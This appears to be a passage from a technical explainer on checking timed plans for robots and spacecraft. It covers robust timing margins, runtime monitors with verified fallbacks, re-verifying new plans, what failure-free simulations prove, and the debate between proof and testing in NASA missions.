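Engineers can test a finished model by recording the machine's events with their times and checking whether the model allows each recording. A warm-up of 63 minutes would refute the heater model. It is less dangerous if the model allows behaviour that the machine never shows. De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin prove in *Almost ASAP Semantics* that a controller that keeps a loose model of its surroundings out of all forbidden states also keeps any more precise version of that model out of them. When in doubt, engineers should therefore choose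 the wider bounds, as long as a workable plan still exists.

Test recordings can show that a model is wrong only if the test equipment behaves like the real machine. Earth Observing-1's testbed had no radio, so no test there could have revealed the voltage rule. *Testbed for Model-based Verification of Cyber-physical Production Systems* (2017) describes a Siemens installation that connects a physical production system to a simulated counterpart. The installation supports both monitoring and tests derived from a model.

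### Commands that arrive early or late

Timing errors affect every plan, because no clock is perfect and no command arrives instantly. Take a gripper that picks parts off a moving belt. Its model has two states and a clock c, which starts when a part passes a sensor:

- MOVING is the initial state. The command "grip" leads to HELD, with the guard c = 10 seconds.
- HELD is the final state.

A plan that sends "grip" at exactly 10 seconds passes the platform check, but on the machine the command may arrive at 10.002 seconds, when the guard is already false, and the gripper rejects it. The check can catch this if it lets the command arrive at any time from 10 − δ to 10 + δ. The plan then fails for every δ greater than zero. An equality guard like this often means the modeller has reduced a range to a single value. If the gripper can close at any time from 9.8 to 10.2 seconds, the model should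 include that range, and the plan then tolerates errors of up to 0.2 seconds.

Bouyer, Markey and Sankur survey ways to make this kind of check systematic in *Robustness in Timed Automata*. In a robust semantics, every guard is widened by a margin δ, so c ≥ 40 becomes c ≥ 40 − δ and c ≤ 60 becomes c ≤ 60 + δ, and the required property must still hold. For the platform's internal transitions, wider guards add behaviours and make the check stricter. But widening the gripper's own guard would make the model accept late commands that the real gripper rejects. Bouyer and colleagues instead describe shrinking such a window by δ at both ends. A command planned inside the smaller window still arrives inside the real one if its timing error is at most δ.

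The rover's drive needs both steps. Suppose the warm-up time, the heater's switch-off timer and the drive command can each be wrong by up to δ minutes:

1. The motors may need until minute 60 + δ to become warm.
2. They may become warm as early as minute 40 − δ and stay warm for only 30 − δ minutes, so the heater may switch off at minute 70 − 2δ.
3. The command itself may be δ early or late, so its planned time must lie between 60 + 2δ and 70 − 3δ.

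The drive at 12:05, in the middle of the original window, tolerates any δ below 1 minute 40 seconds. A drive at 12:04 is better because it tolerates any δ below 2 minutes. No fixed time works if δ is 2 minutes or more.

*Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata* (2024) treats transitions with equality guards as exact and lets timing errors affect the others. This assumption is reasonable when one component both keeps the time and makes the transition, but not when a command has to travel from the executive to a gripper.

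### Small errors that add up

A timing error of a millisecond can matter if the platform repeats it. One example from Bouyer and colleagues is structured like two robots taking turns at a fixture. Robot 1 leaves at most 2 seconds after it last left, and robot 2 arrives at least 2 seconds after it last arrived. At first, robot 2 arrives 1 second after robot 1 has left.

This gap can never shrink if the clocks are exact. But with a margin of δ, robot 1 may leave after 2 + δ seconds and robot 2 may arrive after 2 − δ, so the gap can shrink by 2δ every round. If δ is one millisecond, the gap can close after 500 rounds, or about 17 minutes. A smaller δ only delays the collision. *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (2010) credits Puri with the general discovery that even an infinitely small clock drift can make new states reachable.

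A model is robustly safe if it stays safe when its guards are widened by some δ greater than zero. For a given δ, an engineer can widen the guards and use an ordinary model checker. Finding out whether such a δ exists is no harder in theory than the ordinary check, but Bouyer and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for it when they wrote their survey.

Time-triggered plans avoid some of this accumulation because every command has a time on the same clock, so one late command does not delay the next. The clock itself still drifts, and with an error of 0.001% it is 0.14 seconds off after four hours.

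A delay in reacting can accumulate too. In De Wulf and colleagues' main example, a controller sends a request every second, receives a reply and must acknowledge it before a deadline. The reply comes no earlier than one second after the last acknowledgement. If the controller takes 10 milliseconds to react, the gap between request and acknowledgement grows by 10 milliseconds each round. After 100 rounds it has grown by a full second, and the controller misses a one-second deadline. The ordinary check passes this controller, although no hardware is fast enough to run it at a steady pace. With a two-second deadline, any reaction time below a third of a second works, because the controller waits for each round to finish before sending another request, which stops the delay from growing.

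They also derive what the hardware must achieve. Let L be the longest time the controller's program needs for one loop, P the length of a clock tick, ε the clock's relative error and M the largest number that the model compares a clock with. The program keeps the proved property if

*(2εM + (3 + ε)L + (4 + 2ε)P) / (1 − ε) < Δ,*

where Δ is a reaction time for which the model is safe. De Wulf and colleagues give values for a Lego robot controller: a 6-millisecond loop, a 1-millisecond tick and a clock error of at most 1%. With M at 2 seconds, the left side comes to 63 milliseconds, well below the 333 available. In *Systematic Implementation of Real-Time Models*, the same researchers present tools that check such models and generate code from them. A program that loops once a second, as Perseverance's executive roughly does, would need a tolerance of more than 3 seconds by this formula. The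 drive at 12:05 has that much to spare, but the gripper does not.

### Monitors that test the model during the run

Margins do not help if the heater breaks or someone has entered the wrong number. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use a runtime monitor, a program that checks during execution whether the proof still applies. They derive the monitor's conditions from the verified model by formal proof. If a condition fails, the system switches to a simple fallback action that the proof also covers.

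Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the level x and chooses an inflow f, and it does this again within ε seconds. The tank holds at most m litres, so the proof requires f ≤ (m − x)/ε. With 96 litres in a 100-litre tank and up to 5 seconds between decisions, the limit is 0.8 litres per second. The monitor tests two things:

- **The controller's choice.** If the controller chooses 0.9, the monitor rejects the choice before the valve moves. The controller itself therefore needs no proof, and an AI planner could take its place.
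- **The tank's response.** If the controller chose 0.4, the level should rise by 2 litres in 5 seconds. Any other reading means that the tank no longer behaves like the model.

The proof has to show that every run of the model is safe. The monitor uses the same model but only has to check whether at least one run could have led from the last measurement to the current one. If so, the proof covers what has just happened.

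The second test can come too late. If a faulty valve lets in 1 litre per second instead of 0.8, the tank holds 101 litres at the next measurement and has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer therefore assume a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. If the inflow can exceed the chosen rate by up to 0.2 litres per second, the controller may choose at most 0.6. Without such a limit, a monitor can detect the mismatch but cannot guarantee safety.

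A monitor on the rover's heater would often give more warning. Suppose the motors warm up in 34 minutes, less than the model's minimum of 40. The heater will then switch off at minute 64, one minute before the drive command. The monitor can report the problem at minute 34, which leaves half an hour to find a new plan. If the motors warm up in 38 minutes instead, the drive will still work, but the original proof no longer covers it.

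The idea of a trusted fallback is older. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager refused an improved process because the last change to the controllers' code had stopped production. Running three copies of the software and taking a majority vote would not have helped. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the old copy even if the new version has a bug.

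The Simplex architecture lets different programs control the same machine, as long as each meets the safety requirements. It divides the machine's states into operational states, mishaps and the hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap. Crenshaw (2008) describes the design as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to keep the features of the first and the safety of the second.

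Researchers have since extended the proofs to running code. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three proof programs to connect a verified model to an executable controller and its monitors, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the physical surroundings match the model, so the monitors check that during the run. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists a 2019 successor for ground robots that follow waypoints. For space, NASA has developed the monitoring tools Copilot and Ogma. In *The Road to Safe Space Exploration*, Perez Dominguez presents them as a way to assure software that would cost too much to verify formally or test fully.

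### How much time does the fallback need?

A fallback works only if it starts early enough. For a mobile robot that stops in front of obstacles, the distance it needs is

*v × r + v² / (2a),*

where v is its speed, r the reaction time and a the braking rate. Suppose the monitor takes a measurement every 0.1 seconds, and the computer and brakes need another 0.2 seconds to respond. An obstacle may appear just after a measurement, so r is 0.3 seconds. The other numbers are also invented:

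| Speed | Braking rate | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.55 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.60 m | 1.00 m | 1.60 m |
| 2 m/s, wet floor | 1 m/s² | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.60 m |

At 2 metres per second, the monitor has to trigger the stop when the obstacle is still 1.6 metres away. On a wet floor, stopping takes another metre, so a stop triggered at that distance comes too late. The fallback also depends on a model, but that model contains only a few numbers, which engineers can measure directly.

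Some platforms can reach a point of no return without moving. In the factory example, starting a 20-unit Work step at 31 commits the machine to breaking the process's 50-unit limit. A monitor that raises the alarm at 35 is too late to prevent this. The check has to run just before the command is issued, which is the last moment when refusing it can prevent the violation.

### A new plan needs a new check

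When a monitor reports a problem, the planner usually has to make a new plan, and the old plan's guarantee does not apply to it. The platform keeps changing during planning and checking. If these take five minutes in total, the check must cover every state the platform could be in when they finish, including one in which the heater has just switched off.

On a spacecraft, checking a plan may take much longer than making it. Perseverance's planner shares a processor with the rest of the flight software, and Parjan and Gaines put that processor's speed at 266 million instructions per second. Viehmann and colleagues' program took 41.7 seconds to check a plan with 50 actions and four factory machines. On a computer 50 times slower, the same check would take about 35 minutes. Perseverance makes a new schedule about 16 times per sol, so checks of that length would take more than nine hours of each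 sol.

One option is a smaller check. Perseverance's scheduler already limits its work this way. In one of Parjan and Gaines's tests, a plan file held 20 activities and the limit was ten. The first schedule contained the ten highest-priority activities, and the next two runs added five each. A checker could also examine only the next few activities, but the last of them must then leave the rover in a state where it can safely wait.

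The executive can also skip a new check if the delayed plan is still within its robustness envelope or the set of safe timings from Panjkovic and colleagues' extended program.

When only a new plan will work, the platform should first go to a safe resting state, or continue with the old plan if that is still safe. The executive switches to the new plan only after that plan has passed its check, and only from a state that the check covered. If the model is right and every plan leads to a safe resting state, this rule keeps the platform safe through any number of plan changes.

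### What failure-free simulations prove

If a check takes too long, engineers can simulate the plan many times instead. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 runs, this bound is about 1%.

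Simulation can miss a problem that proof with a model checker finds at once. In the heater example, a drive at 12:10:30 fails if the motors warm up in 40.5 minutes or less. If all warm-up times from 40 to 60 minutes are equally likely, 2.5% of runs fail, and 100 simulated runs have an 8% chance of missing the problem. Engineers who simulate only cold mornings, when warming takes at least 45 minutes, will never find it, even with a million runs.

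By the same rule, even a long test can prove little about rare failures. A factory's protective stop normally has to fail dangerously less than once per million hours. Proving this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years. Before Deep Space 1's flight, Remote Agent ran for over 300 hours in ground tests without a deadlock. Even if those hours had been a fair sample of flight conditions, they could not have ruled out a rate of one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock during the experiment's roughly 48 hours would have been 38%.

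The runs also have to be new, because if engineers or a language model change a plan until it passes the same 300 simulations, those simulations are no longer independent evidence and the 3/n rule does not apply. The pass condition can be wrong too. In an analysis of failed robot trials reported by Li and colleagues, about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction did not mention or that conflicted with it. They also point out that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the real robot.

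Simulation has a large advantage over model checking because it can use a much richer model, as the digital twin of Perseverance does.

### Do real missions need proof or testing?

The history of space missions seems to favour testing over formal analysis. In his 2022 paper on formal methods for space autonomy, Chien reviewed seven pieces of flight software, most of them for autonomy, and found that testing and reviews made up most of the effort on each. Besides the thing to check, which may be the program itself, a formal analysis needs a description of how the language or algorithm works and another of the property to check. These descriptions take great effort to write and serve mainly the analysis. Both can contain errors, so they may need checking too. Curiosity's developers did use the model checker SPIN to look for concurrency errors in critical code, but those who did this work were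 among the world's leading experts.

Testing can work well under good conditions, as it did for a small satellite called IPEX. Its flight computer ran Linux, so tests on ordinary workstations ran in nearly the same environment as the flight. The satellite also did not actively control its orientation, so there were fewer rules to test.

Chien still argues that formal methods may be the best chance for reliable autonomy, because the number of test cases grows very quickly as software becomes more complex, and reviews take too much human effort. He also cites rates for the defects that remain after testing, from 0.1 per thousand lines of code for the Space Shuttle to 1.4 in a broader survey. At those rates, the roughly 56,000 lines of Perseverance's planner would contain between about 6 and 78 defects. Anomalies are not the same as defects, but the six anomalies seen on Mars by February 2025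 suggest that the planner's tests were very good and still left errors.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a formal method. Chien's 2022 paper includes static analysers. His 2025 talk on Perseverance classes the proof that the scheduler always finishes as an informal method, although it is a mathematical argument about every possible input. If such hand-written proofs count as formal, missions have relied on proof more than the survey suggests.

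Other NASA engineers are giving formal methods a larger role, though not in direct reply to Chien. Goodloe, Munoz and Perez, in *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley*, point to a record dating back to the 1970s that includes proofs about clock synchronisation and aircraft separation. For the Gateway lunar station, *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft* describes formal contracts between the parts of the control software. Each contract lists what a component may assume about the others and what it must then guarantee. Checking a contract does not require a model of the whole station, which reduces the size problem Chien describes. Badger (2026), in *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, still presents this control architecture as work for a future station, so it does not yet answer the objection that flown missions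 have relied on tests.

Whether proof or testing works better depends on where the errors are. Proof suits small, reusable code in which rare timings can cause failures, such as monitors, fallbacks and executives like the one that deadlocked on Deep Space 1. But a proof cannot reveal errors in the model it relies on, and almost half of the problem reports about Remote Agent's planner concerned its model. Engineers need to check the numbers in a platform model by measuring and testing the machine itself.
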